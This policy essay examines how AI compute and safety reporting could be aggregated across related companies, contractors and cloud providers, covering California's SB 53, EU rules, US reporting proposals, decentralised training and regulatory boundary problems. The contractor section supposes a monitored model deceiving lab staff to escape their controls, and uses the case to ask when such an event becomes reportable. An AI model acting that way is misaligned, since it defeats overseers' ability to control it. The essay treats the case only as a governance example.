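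The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who start work in December will therefore have no agreed standard for judging those controls.

Google and Meta signed the pledge as whole companies, so a safety team elsewhere in the group might satisfy it even if that team had little influence over the AI lab. A useful standard would require each company to state who can delay a release and whether the safety team reports to that person.

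### Contractors who find a problem

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. But its whistleblower protections cover only a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Unlike earlier drafts of the bill, the final definition does not expressly include contractors or unpaid advisers.

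METR's six staff at Anthropic do the kind of work this definition describes, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. But their employer, METR, is not a frontier developer, so they probably don't count as covered employees. They depend mainly on METR's right to publish under its agreement with Anthropic. Contractor's staff would have no such right unless Contractor had negotiated one. California's general whistleblower law might protect them from retaliation by Contractor, but it wouldn't stop Lab from cancelling the contract.

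An employee who talks to an outside assessor may have little legal protection. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. thezvi wrote that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

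The developer is also responsible for reporting incidents. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A contractor has no such duty, although it can report incidents through the channel that the state must provide for the public.

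Suppose Contractor monitors Lab's model and sees it deceive Lab's staff to escape their controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That would be a critical safety incident. If Contractor takes ten days to tell Lab, it is unclear whether Lab has 15 days left to report it or only five, because the law doesn't specify whether a contractor's discovery counts as the developer's. Lab could reduce the uncertainty by requiring Contractor to report such events within a day. If Contractor had provoked the deception in a test designed to do so, it wouldn't count as an incident under the law.

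The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further by requiring qualified, independent outsiders to test models with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. Signatories can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a suitable assessment, or if they search early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also give evaluators enough access, information and time to do the work properly.

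European whistleblower law covers contractors more clearly than SB 53 does. It protects people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. An employee of Contractor in Europe could report Lab to the authorities and be protected from retaliation if she had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true.

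## How could reports from several companies be added up?

Firms that test a developer's models or supply its computing power or data keep their own records of that work. In the invented group, Sister and Cloud each know what Lab ran on their machines, and Contractor knows how it made Lab's data. A government that wanted one compute figure for Lab's model could ask Parent to report for the whole group, ask Lab to account for the project, or ask each company that owns machines to report who used them.

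### A consolidated report from the parent

Corporate groups already combine their companies' accounts into one set, and Parent could do the same for compute. It would list the companies it controls, using whatever test of control the law sets. Each company would report its compute for the same period in the same unit. Parent would then add the figures, counting compute only once when one company supplied it to another.

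Removing duplicates can change the total a great deal. Suppose Lab reports using 7.5 units of compute (one unit is 10^25 FLOP), 5 on Sister's machines and 2.5 on Cloud's. Sister reports that its machines performed 10 units, 5 for Lab and 5 to train its own teacher model. The two reports add up to 17.5 units, but both include Lab's 5 units on Sister's machines. Counting those once shows that the group used 12.5 units.

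One company signs a consolidated report, and that company can order its subsidiaries to open their records. The report would include Sister's teacher model, which Lab might leave out of its own report, but not Contractor's work, because Parent doesn't control Contractor. The total also doesn't distinguish a group that trained one very large model from a group that trained fifty small ones. Consolidation therefore works better for rules based on a company's size, such as the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, than for rules based on a model's training compute.

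### An itemised account of each project

The itemised account that Casper and colleagues recommend would include a reason for every estimate and exemption. Lab would open the account when it began planning the model, and enter each piece of work with the company that did it, the machines it ran on and the evidence for the figure. Contractor and Sister would have to supply their own entries. The finished account might look like this:

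| Work | Done by | Machines | Units of 10^25 FLOP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, first part | Lab | Sister's | 5 | Lab's logs |
| Main training, second part | Lab | Cloud's | 1 | Lab's logs |
| Reward models | Lab | Cloud's | 0.5 | Lab's logs |
| Discarded versions | Lab | Cloud's | 1 | Lab's logs |
| Teacher model | Sister | Sister's | 5 | Sister's statement |
| Synthetic data | Contractor | Another provider's | 3 | Contractor's statement |
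| **Total** | | | **15.5** | |

The items are more useful than the total because governments disagree about what to count. A regulator that exempts teacher models can subtract 5 and keep the rest. Readers can also see doubtful decisions in the account. If Lab left out some basic research because the results might help several models, it would have to explain the omission, and an auditor could disagree. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish templates, acceptable estimation methods and tolerable margins of error.

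A developer could publish part of such an account before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, builds on voluntary commitments that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. He proposes that a developer disclose the expected dates and compute of a large training run, and the location, owner and total computing power of each cluster it will use. The developer would also name the outside testers it has hired and state what resources and how many weeks they will have. Anyone could then compare the plan with what happened. If Lab had announced six weeks of outside testing and released the model after two, it would have to explain the difference.

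The weakness of a project account is that the developer writes it. The developer may prefer low estimates, and it can't include work that its suppliers haven't told it about.

### Customer records from cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as a source of evidence independent of the developer. It compares them to banks, which already identify their customers, keep records and report certain transactions. A provider could keep records of large customers' computing, check what those customers report to the government, and cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

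Providers already have much of the necessary information, including who pays, which machines each customer has and for how many hours. The six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often also collected technical data, such as how busy the chips were and how much information passed between them. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its billing records. Suppose Cloud's records show that Lab rented H100s for a total of 17.6 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of the peak speed that the European Commission uses for them, Lab performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The 40% is an assumption, and the figure would be 1.9 × 10^25 at 30% or 3.1 × 10^25 at 50%. Measurements from the chips would narrow the range, but Cloud's terms of service would have to allow it to collect and use them for this purpose.

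Heim and colleagues also extend their proposal to companies that supply computing power only to themselves, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. They acknowledge that such a company's reports are less reliable. Sister and Lab both gain if Lab's model succeeds, so Sister has a motive to under-report Lab's use. Cloud has less motive to do so, unless it has invested in Lab. For closely linked companies, Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspections.

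### The American proposals of 2024

The United States came close to collecting reports from both developers and providers. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require them. In January 2024 the department sent developers a mandatory survey and proposed a rule for cloud providers. Under the rule, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

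A second proposal, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (September 2024), would have required quarterly notices from any American person or organisation that was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at the Commission's figure for the chip's speed.

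After a notice, the department would have sent questions about the company's training plans, the security of its models, its red-teaming results, and who owned and possessed the model weights. The company would have had 30 days to answer. If it then had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

The rule would have been of limited help in adding up the work of related companies. It required each person or organisation to report separately and did not provide for combining affiliates' compute. It covered the foreign branches of American companies but not subsidiaries registered abroad. In the invented group, Lab's own main run of 6 × 10^25 operations would not have triggered a notice. Sister and Cloud might each have reported a cluster, so the government would have learned where the machines were, but not that both clusters had served the same model unless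 it asked the right follow-up question.

The wording on clusters might also have produced two reports for the same machines. A financing company that buys chips "acquires" a cluster, and the developer that leases them arguably "comes into possession" of it. Having both reports would help trace responsibility, but anyone adding up the country's computing power would have to recognise the duplicate.

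Neither proposal became a working system. The September rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes it as repealed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the cloud rule as not enacted in March 2025.

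### What replaced them

Newer American measures focus on foreign access to chips. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports might identify suspicious customers, but they couldn't produce a total because they would leave out customers that providers didn't suspect.

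The November 2026 export rule on remote access requires much more information about companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers may need to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule depends on the user's ultimate parent and covers services sold through intermediaries. The rule also introduces licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but they must file monthly reports.

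A data centre's refusal or inability to give enough information about its customers counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The US rule it describes can also require a licence when someone uses the computing power to train a model and then provides that model to a restricted company. An exporter may therefore have to ask who will receive the model as well as who will rent the machines.

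These duties could produce some of the records needed to add up companies' reports, particularly records on ultimate parents. But the government is collecting them to control exports, and they would not show how much compute an American developer had used on an American model.

### What the reports must have in common

Anyone combining reports must be able to tell when two of them refer to the same company. Lab might appear under its trading name in Sister's records and under a subsidiary's name in Cloud's. A common code would solve this, and finance already has one, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. Its public records can include a company's direct and ultimate parents. Those records follow the accounting rules for consolidation, so Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI wouldn't link the two companies.

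The code that identifies a company's parent needs a date because ownership can change. Cursor worked with SpaceXAI on Grok 4.5 before SpaceX had finished buying Cursor. A database that listed only current owners would later show the project as the work of one group, although the companies had different owners at the time.

The project also needs a code. Lab would create it at the start and give it to Sister, Cloud and Contractor, and Contractor would pass it to the provider whose machines it rents. Without the code, that provider would know that Contractor had used 3 units but not that the work was for Lab.

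Some work contributes to several projects. If Contractor sells the same dataset to three developers, each model's account should include the 3 units used to make it. Adding the three models' totals would then count those 3 units three times. If the dataset had its own code, a regulator could include it in each model's total but count it only once in the national total.

Reports in different units can't be added, so a provider that reports its capacity in H100e would first have to convert it to operations. Companies may also count operations differently. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which the 2024 rule counted as two operations. If Cloud counted it as one, Lab's 2.5 units would appear as 1.25.

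The reports must also cover the same periods. A run that begins in February and ends in May will appear in two quarterly reports, and a reader who saw only one of them would underestimate its size. Each report should include the project's total to date along with the figure for the quarter.

Finally, reports should mark any computing that one company supplied to another. A parent company needs this to remove sales within its group. A regulator needs it too, because some cloud providers rent machines from others.

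### Adding up the work on one model

Suppose the providers report only the work that went into Lab's model:

| Provider | Customer | Work | Units of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | Lab | Training | 5 |
| Sister | Sister itself | Teacher model | 5 |
| Cloud | Lab | Training, reward models and discarded versions | 2.5 |
| Another provider | Contractor | Synthetic data | 3 |

A regulator could add these figures in four ways, each requiring more information than the one before:

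| Method | Total | Above 10 units (10^26)? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By customer at each provider | 5 at most | No | Anything the customer did elsewhere |
| All of Lab's accounts | 7.5 | No | Sister's teacher and Contractor's data |
| Parent's group | 12.5 | Yes | Contractor's data |
| The whole project | 15.5 | Yes | Work that nobody recorded under the project's code |

If each provider checks only its own customers, none of them finds a total close to 10^26 operations. Whoever combines the reports needs a code for Lab to match its accounts at Sister and Cloud. Adding Sister's own work requires a record that Lab and Sister have the same parent. Adding Contractor's work requires the project code, because no ownership record connects Contractor to Lab.

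The right total may be lower than the highest one. The European Commission's counting rules give only 9 units for this model, because they exempt some kinds of work. To calculate that figure, a regulator would need to know what kind of work each entry was. None of the counting rules gives the group's total of 12.5, because that total is based on ownership and so includes the teacher but leaves out the bought data.

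Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that pooled records from providers may also reveal workloads that a developer has split to stay below a threshold.

### When the same records include other work

Real customers use their machines for more than one model. Suppose that Lab also used 4 units on Cloud's machines to answer its customers' requests, Sister used 2 on its own machines to train a fraud-detection model, and Contractor used 5 at the other provider to make data for a different developer. None of this contributed to Lab's model, but without project codes it would enter the totals:

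| Method | Work on the model | With the unrelated work |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single account | 5 | 8 |
| All of Lab's accounts | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Parent's group | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| All the companies involved | 15.5 | 26.5 |

Lab's total now passes 10^26 only because it has been serving customers. The largest account belongs to Contractor, which hasn't trained a model.

Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total still sets an upper limit on any one workload the customer ran. If all of Lab's accounts came to 2 units, there would be no need to check them for a run of 10. But the limit covers only the work Lab ran itself. Here Lab's accounts come to 11.5 units, while its model took 15.5, because two other companies contributed. A low total for a developer therefore doesn't prove that its model took little compute.

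Providers might exclude some unrelated work by distinguishing training from inference. In one study cited by Heim and colleagues, software trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads could identify with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues warn that results might be worse in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a report to the government.

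Even perfectly separating training from inference would give the wrong total in this example. Contractor made Lab's data by running a finished model, so that work would look like inference. A regulator that counted only training would correctly exclude Lab's 4 units of customer requests, but it would also wrongly exclude Contractor's 3 units for Lab and mistakenly include Sister's fraud-detection model. The total would be 14.5 units, close to the correct 15.5 only because the two errors nearly cancel.

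### What greenhouse gas accounting offers

The GHG Protocol's standard for company emissions deals with similar problems, and its three ways of drawing a company's boundary are easiest to compare in a joint venture. Suppose Parent owns 40% of a venture and Cloud owns 60%. Cloud controls the venture's finances, but Parent operates its machines. The venture performs 10 units of computing, which the owners could report as follows:

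| Method | Parent reports | Cloud reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Financial control | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Operational control | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Parent uses operational control, Cloud uses financial | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Parent uses financial control, Cloud uses operational | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three methods gives the right total if both owners use the same one. If each owner chooses its own, the same machines can be counted twice or not at all. The GHG Protocol has let companies choose their method, which is tolerable for a company tracking its own emissions from year to year. But a regulator that adds up companies' reports should allow only one method.

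Operational control would probably suit safety rules best, since the company that runs the machines can pause a training run and has the logs. Equity share fairly reflects what investors own, but a regulator who sees 40% of a training run assigned to Parent learns little about who can stop it.

Under the same standard, a company reports its emissions in three accounts called scopes: its direct emissions, those from the energy it buys, and those elsewhere in its chain of suppliers and customers. Different companies' accounts overlap by design. When a power station burns gas to supply a factory that makes car parts, the same emissions count in the power station's direct account, the factory's energy account and the carmaker's supply-chain account. Each company can do something to reduce them, so each has a reason to measure them.

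Parent could likewise report 12.5 units as its group's own work and Contractor's 3 units in a separate supply-chain account. Contractor would report the same 3 units as its own work. Adding up only the companies' own work gives 15.5 units and counts nothing twice. Adding the supply-chain account as well gives 18.5, because it counts Contractor's 3 units twice. The overlap is harmless as long as nobody adds the two accounts together, and having to report Contractor's work gives Parent a reason to ask Contractor for its figures.

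AI reports would need project accounts in addition to company accounts, because the same amount of computing may produce one powerful model or a thousand weak ones. The company standard for emissions can work without breaking down a company's total by product, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever product it came from.

### Secrecy, cost and checking

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from competitors. Belfield notes that the expected dates and compute of a training run could reveal when a model will appear, how capable it may be and what it costs to make. He suggests publishing some details and giving the rest only to trusted bodies such as the developer's home government. Reporting to a government or publicly should also avoid the competition-law problems that can arise when a few rivals exchange secrets.

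The 2024 rule would have relied on a law that forbids the department from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. But a ban on publication doesn't limit what providers can learn. If Anthropic attached a project code to the work it runs on SpaceX's machines, SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, might be able to see when a new model had begun training. Using a different code for the same project at each provider, with a list matching the codes that only the regulator could read, would reveal less.

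Customers in other countries may worry more about the American government than about competitors. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. They suggest that a provider could report customers in an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some of the information. This would protect customers better but make the reports harder to add up, because those on one project might go to several governments.

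The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects to broad duties to identify and monitor AI customers. It argues that officials couldn't easily separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that companies might avoid the field rather than accept closer scrutiny. It says governments should first try tougher penalties, better enforcement and stronger security. The objection is much weaker against a system limited to customers that use very large amounts of computing power, because few private individuals could afford even a hundredth of 10^26 operations and the reports need not include what anyone asked a model.

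Such a narrow system would also require little work from the largest companies. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, and that answering its survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, the working time of two or three employees. Belfield adds that developers already have nearly all the information he wants them to disclose, because they must plan large training runs in detail.

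Neither estimate includes suppliers. The department's survey didn't require every data contractor to keep accounts for every model, and a small contractor may not know how much compute its work uses. Exempting suppliers below a certain size would avoid most of this cost, but the project's compute total would then be only a minimum.

Reports are easiest to check when two independent companies have records of the same work. If Lab's account lists 2.5 units on Cloud's machines, an auditor can compare that figure with Cloud's bills. Erben and colleagues also think a provider could check a developer's compute without seeing the developer's secrets. A match with Sister's records is weaker evidence because Parent controls both Lab and Sister, so an auditor might also want to check Sister's electricity use or inspect its machines.

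Neither kind of match proves what the computing was used for. Some newer chips have protected areas that could let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which dataset it used, without showing the provider its code or data. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully tested it in ordinary commercial use.

Contractor's 3 units would be the hardest to check. The provider's bills can confirm roughly how much computing Contractor used in total, but that total includes the 5 units for another developer. To divide it correctly, an auditor would need Contractor's own records of which data it made for each developer, and the other developer's contract may keep its share secret.

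## Can any reporting boundary capture all the risk?

Even complete reports cover only the companies and activities inside some boundary, and if being inside it carries legal duties, companies have a reason to move work outside. Financial regulators have long faced this difficulty, which the economist Charles Goodhart named the "boundary problem" during the 2008 financial crisis.

### The argument from finance

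Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that any regulation that has an effect stops firms from doing something profitable, so the firms it covers usually earn less than they otherwise would. Firms just outside the boundary can offer customers something similar without bearing that cost, so business moves to them.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, illustrates this with "narrow banks", which would hold only safe, easily sold assets. Deposits in them would carry little risk but pay little interest, because the assets would earn little. Savers would therefore prefer ordinary banks in good times and rush back to narrow banks in a panic, which would worsen the crisis at the ordinary ones.

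Regulated firms also move their own business outside the rules. Before the 2008 crisis, banks set up separate companies to hold investments outside banking rules, and the risk came back to the banks when markets fell. When rules apply only above a certain size, firms tend to cluster just below it.

Goodhart and his co-authors reject both ways of removing the boundary, regulating every financial firm or regulating none, as unworkable. They would draw it where few customers are likely to switch across it, and cover only firms whose failure would seriously disrupt a market. A firm could avoid regulation by shrinking, which they welcome because a smaller firm does less damage if it fails.

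In AI, staying below a threshold is not always harmless. Lab could do it by training a less capable model, which would probably make the public safer, but it could also have Sister carry out half of the training, which would leave the model just as dangerous.

### What a developer would gain by moving

Goodhart's premise that rules are costly is weak for the American state laws. New York's main penalty for a first violation will be at most $1 million, and by Josh You's estimate Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Some developers may even gain from regulation, since Goodhart and his co-authors note that rules can raise profits by giving customers more confidence in a product. A hospital, for example, might well prefer a model whose developer has to report incidents.

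A rule that delayed releases would cost developers much more than one that required them to publish a safety framework, so they would have a much stronger reason to reorganise to avoid it. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a three-month delay could cost its developer $3 billion, and some customers might switch to a rival in the meantime.

When a rule is costly, business can move outside it before the government extends it. Some Chinese companies reportedly rented chips abroad that export controls prevented them from buying, and the United States responded in November 2026 with its rule on remote access. In Britain in the 1970s, much property lending took place at "fringe banks" outside the main controls. Those banks collapsed with the property market in 1973, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

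### Which work could move outside

Lab could easily replace many of its suppliers of data, tools and access, because a firm needs little equipment to write training examples, build software around a model or resell subscriptions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when duties increase with assessed risk, companies have an incentive to shift functions to other organisations and leave users or intermediaries with the risk. For example, if a law required extra tests from any company that trained a model to find software weaknesses, Lab could sell a general model and let a small customer do that training.

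The largest clusters are much harder to replace. Five American companies owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and even projects that want to be independent of them need a large supplier. Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs, began its biggest run in September. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and was to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December:

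C ≈ 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is only a quarter of the EU's threshold, yet Marin relied on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

### Training without one large cluster

Developers may come to depend less on single large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates machines at several distant sites. Decentralised training uses machines contributed by many people or companies, without a central coordinator. In both, each site usually trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges a compressed summary of the changes with the others.

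*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used distributed training for a 12-billion-parameter model, with machines in four regions of the United States and connections no faster than existing links between data centres. The method can combine different generations of chips in one run and use machines that would otherwise be idle. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*, expects it to supplement the biggest clusters, not replace them.

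Power shortages could make distributed training more attractive. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first. An inspector who saw only one of those dozen sites would underestimate the size of the run, but the company coordinating it could still report the total compute.

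Decentralised training has no such company, at least in principle. When its developers described it in March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind, producing a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that participants could join and leave without anyone's approval, while software scored their contributions and chose which to use. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which provide far more computing power than a home computer but only a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster's. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

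*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Dean Ball, Hyperdimensional, 2024) noted that nobody knew whether a developer could split training among data centres with different owners. Covenant-72B shows that it can, at a modest scale. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. According to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), an article by an advocate of the approach, a later run in June 2026 used thousands of chips of different kinds but trained a model with only 8 billion parameters.

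Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Compute for the decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough machines to catch up this decade.

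Decentralized training runs could reach the legal thresholds much sooner than they could catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds don't rise with it. If runs grew twentyfold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in the spring of 2027 and California's threshold of 10^26 around the end of that year. That rate may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI calculates that a network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

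A decentralised run also gains less performance from each operation. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that training on 10,000 separate groups of machines might take six times as many operations to reach the same performance. A compute threshold would therefore tend to overstate a decentralised model's abilities. Finding the run is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

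### Would a regulator notice?

Goodhart's argument may still matter less for frontier AI than for finance, because few companies can train the largest models and governments already know who they are. If one of them moved its main training runs to an unfamiliar affiliate, its chip suppliers, power companies and employees would all know, and a regulator would probably hear about it and could then extend the boundary. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a boundary that changes over time and covers only frontier projects and the main compute providers, so companies would have less reason to stay just below a fixed threshold.

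This answer works well for large training runs, but less well as more of a model's ability comes from later training or from longer reasoning during use. In that case, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects more companies to be able to build leading systems, so officials could no longer rely on a short list of names. The answer also does little to address data contractors and resellers, which are already numerous.

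Officials can also watch a company closely and still misunderstand its business. The banks that set up outside companies before 2008 were large and well known, yet many of their supervisors seemed surprised in 2007 by how heavily the banks relied on these companies. A regulator could similarly know both Lab and Contractor well without realising that Contractor had taken over most of Lab's post-training.

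### Who is responsible inside a wide boundary

If no company tried to avoid a rule and each reported everything it knew, a boundary around all six invented companies would include nearly all the work on Lab's model, but it would not determine which company should deal with a problem.

For example, criminals might buy access from Reseller and use the model to write fraudulent messages. Reseller knows the customers' names, Cloud has the logs, and Lab can retrain the model. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to act. Parent signs the group's report but may know less about the fraud than any of them.

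A law could assign each task to one company, so that Reseller closes accounts and Lab retrains the model. That would make responsibility clearer, but it would replace one wide boundary with several narrow ones. If Reseller can recognise the fraud only with Cloud's logs, both companies could comply with the law while the fraud continued.

Decentralised training would make responsibility even harder to assign. Covenant-72B had an identifiable developer, the company Covenant AI, and Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. If a system were fully decentralised, a regulator might learn exactly how much compute a model had used but find nobody who could stop the training.

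### Work that belongs to several models

Companies cannot always divide their compute among models, even with perfect records. Suppose Lab spends 3 units of 10^25 FLOP on experiments that improve two models, which take another 8 and 4 units to train. Lab could divide the experiments in at least three ways:

| How Lab assigns the experiments | Larger model | Smaller model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
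| All 3 units to each model | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Half to each | 9.5 | 5.5 | 15 |
| In proportion to each model's own training | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Only the first method puts the larger model above 10^26 operations, and it counts the experiments twice in the sum. Lab's logs can be used to confirm that it used 15 units in total, but not which division is correct, because the same experiments served both models. A regulator can choose a method, or exempt experiments from which only people learned, as the European Commission does. Either choice would make reports consistent, but wouldn't reveal how much the experiments contributed to each model.

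### Harmless parts and dangerous combinations

Some risks may not belong to any one model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, could first arise from a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but individually lack general intelligence. They compare such groups to companies, and to markets in which many participants together achieve what none could alone.

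This is a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows why it would matter for testing. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and each of three models is good at a different one. Each model succeeds at its best step 90% of the time and at the other two 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, one model's chance of completing the whole task is:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, or about 1%

If each model does its best step and passes the work on without errors, the chance is:

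0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Someone who tested each model separately on the whole task would conclude that all three were nearly harmless. Adding up their training compute would not reveal the danger either, because three models that were all good at the same step could have the same total but would complete the task only about 1% of the time.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Testers can't close the gap by trying every combination, because just 20 models make 1,140 possible groups of three, even before anyone changes their instructions or tools. They could begin with models that companies already sell together or connect to the same equipment, though this would miss combinations that customers assemble themselves.

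### Four kinds of boundary

A regulator can draw a boundary around companies, models, data centres or tested capabilities. Each leaves out something important:

| Boundary | What it includes | What it misses | How activity could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | All of a company's models, spending and internal use | Work by suppliers and partners | The company gives work to a separate firm |
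| Models | The compute and data behind one model | Later additions, and several models working together | The developer keeps each model just below a threshold |
| Data centres | Large amounts of computing and the customers who rent it | The purpose of the work, and runs spread over many sites | The customer divides the work among smaller sites |
| Tested capabilities | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that nobody tests for or that need better tools | The developer avoids looking for dangerous abilities |

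Covenant-72B would fall below the existing compute thresholds for models, and a rule on large data centres might not apply to participants that each supplied only a few chips. But its developers published the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can test it. By contrast, if Lab trains a very large model on Sister's machines and uses it only internally, Sister could report the run, but outsiders couldn't test the model without Lab's help.

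A regulator that uses more than one kind of boundary can also look for mismatches. If a data centre reports a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and no developer has declared a model of that size, the regulator should ask what the run was for. If a model performs far better than others trained with similar compute, its developer may have left the compute used for a teacher model or bought data out of the total. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a report is false, because the cause may be innocent, such as a more efficient training method.

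### What better accounting could fix

With complete and honest records in a common format, an official could remove double counting and include work by affiliates and contractors. The official would still need a rule for shared experiments, but could apply the same rule to every developer.

Those records would not show what a model can do. Someone has to test the model to find out, preferably with the tools that serious customers use. Someone also has to test whether models are dangerous in combination.

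Other problems require firms outside the developer to act, for example by closing the account of a customer Lab doesn't know. A law could require Cloud and Reseller to look for misuse and act on it, and Contractor to report alarming results to the regulator as well as to Lab. A developer might achieve some of this through contracts, but not with an illegal reseller or someone who has downloaded an open model.

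New duties on these firms would create new boundaries, and some customers would have a reason to move to firms outside them. If the law exempted resellers with fewer than ten employees, for example, a two-person reseller with good software could serve thousands of customers who wanted to avoid checks. An exemption based on how much access a reseller sells would be harder to exploit, because the reseller would lose it once sales to those customers passed the limit.
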